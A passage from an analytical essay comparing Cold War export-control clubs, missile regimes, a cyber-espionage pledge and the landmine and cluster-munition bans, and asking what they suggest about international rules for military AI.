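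*Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) credits export controls with a critical role in the West's victory. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably slowed Soviet military technology, but think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb what it acquired mattered more. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes more countries, among them Russia, but its rules are much weaker. It names no target countries and lets each member make its own licensing decisions.

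The G7 states designed the Missile Technology Control Regime to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agreed to be especially reluctant to export rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Each member applies the regime's guidelines through its own law. Argentina ended its Condor II missile project and joined in 1993, under heavy American pressure. Brazil and South Africa joined two years later. Membership improved such countries' reputation with suppliers of space technology.

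In the early 1990s China promised to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime in return for relief from American sanctions. It applied for membership in 2004, but the members did not admit it because they doubted its export controls. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan went on building missiles, partly with foreign help. The regime made missile programmes more expensive and delayed some of them, but it could not stop a determined government that had a willing supplier.

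The United States long refused to sell large armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China, which is not a member, sold them drones instead. In 2020 the United States loosened its reading of the regime's guidelines for slower drones.

In 2002 states adopted a more modest rule, the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment that grew out of discussions among the regime's members. Participants announce missile and space launches in advance and exchange information about their programmes. The code has spread further, with more than 140 states joining, perhaps because it does not require them to give up any missiles.

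In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. That September Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. In November G20 leaders adopted the same rule for all their members.

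The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may all have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. China denied this, and the G20 had no way to investigate. The two rivals had quickly produced the wording of a global norm, but its effect on conduct was probably partial and did not last.

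**Landmines and cluster munitions.** The founders of the treaties banning these weapons were mostly small and middle-sized states that had lost patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The negotiators allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and did not sign when it failed to get one, but 122 states signed the treaty.

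Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. When the CCW would not start negotiations on a ban in late 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and they adopted a treaty in May 2008. Three years later the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments opposed it because they feared it would legitimize newer ones. Because the CCW decides by consensus, they were able to block the protocol and protect the stricter 2008 treaty.

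Both treaties changed their members' behavior. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and parties to the cluster convention had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. The treaties also influenced some governments that refused to join. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States used hardly any after 1991. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

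This influence weakened when governments thought they needed the weapons. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. By February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, and their governments did not want to give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Brekelmans described the same fear about AI.

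Clubs outside defence have been better at spreading their rules when they could withhold something valuable. The world trade agreement began in the 1940s with 23 countries and had 161 members by 2015. Falkner attributes much of this growth to benefits that only members received, such as lower tariffs. The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, got its standards into the International Monetary Fund's work and UN Security Council resolutions, according to Patrick. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. A club on military AI could offer members access to chips or joint projects, but the United States controls much of that access and has rejected even voluntary limits.

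### Where AI differs

CoCom's members tried to block exports of machines that had to be shipped and needed spare parts. A trained AI model is a file, and every copy works as well as the original. Lind and Mastanduno describe Soviet factory managers who depended on British engineers for instructions as detailed as how to open a valve. China's AI companies need no such help. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no supplier club can get them back. Supplier clubs can do more about chips, though buyers can get around chip controls by renting computing power remotely.

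Private companies also hold much more of the capability in AI than they did in the missile programmes of the 1980s, so a government that promises restraint must make its companies comply. The 2015 pledge covered theft that governments conduct or "knowingly support", which left room to argue over hackers with unclear ties to the state. A similar promise about AI would need to say what a government owes its partners when a company acts alone. But only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a small group of governments could regulate most of those companies if it included both the United States and China.

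The largest difference may be how easily compliance can be checked. Observers can count destroyed mines, and doctors can recognise the injuries that mines cause, but the wreckage of a drone usually does not show whether a person approved the target. A state can break the rule with a software update, so a cheater in the game above could start at once and might not be discovered for many rounds.

Rules are therefore more likely to spread from a small group if they cover things outsiders can observe. Governments could announce large exercises with autonomous systems, as members of the Hague Code do with missile launches, or exchange reports of accidents. A ban among willing states might also persuade manufacturers to stop advertising weapons that find and attack people without supervision. Textron could not claim to have given up cluster munitions while selling the same weapon under another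 description, but a drone maker could sell an aircraft that requires human approval before it fires, and the buyer could remove that requirement with an update.
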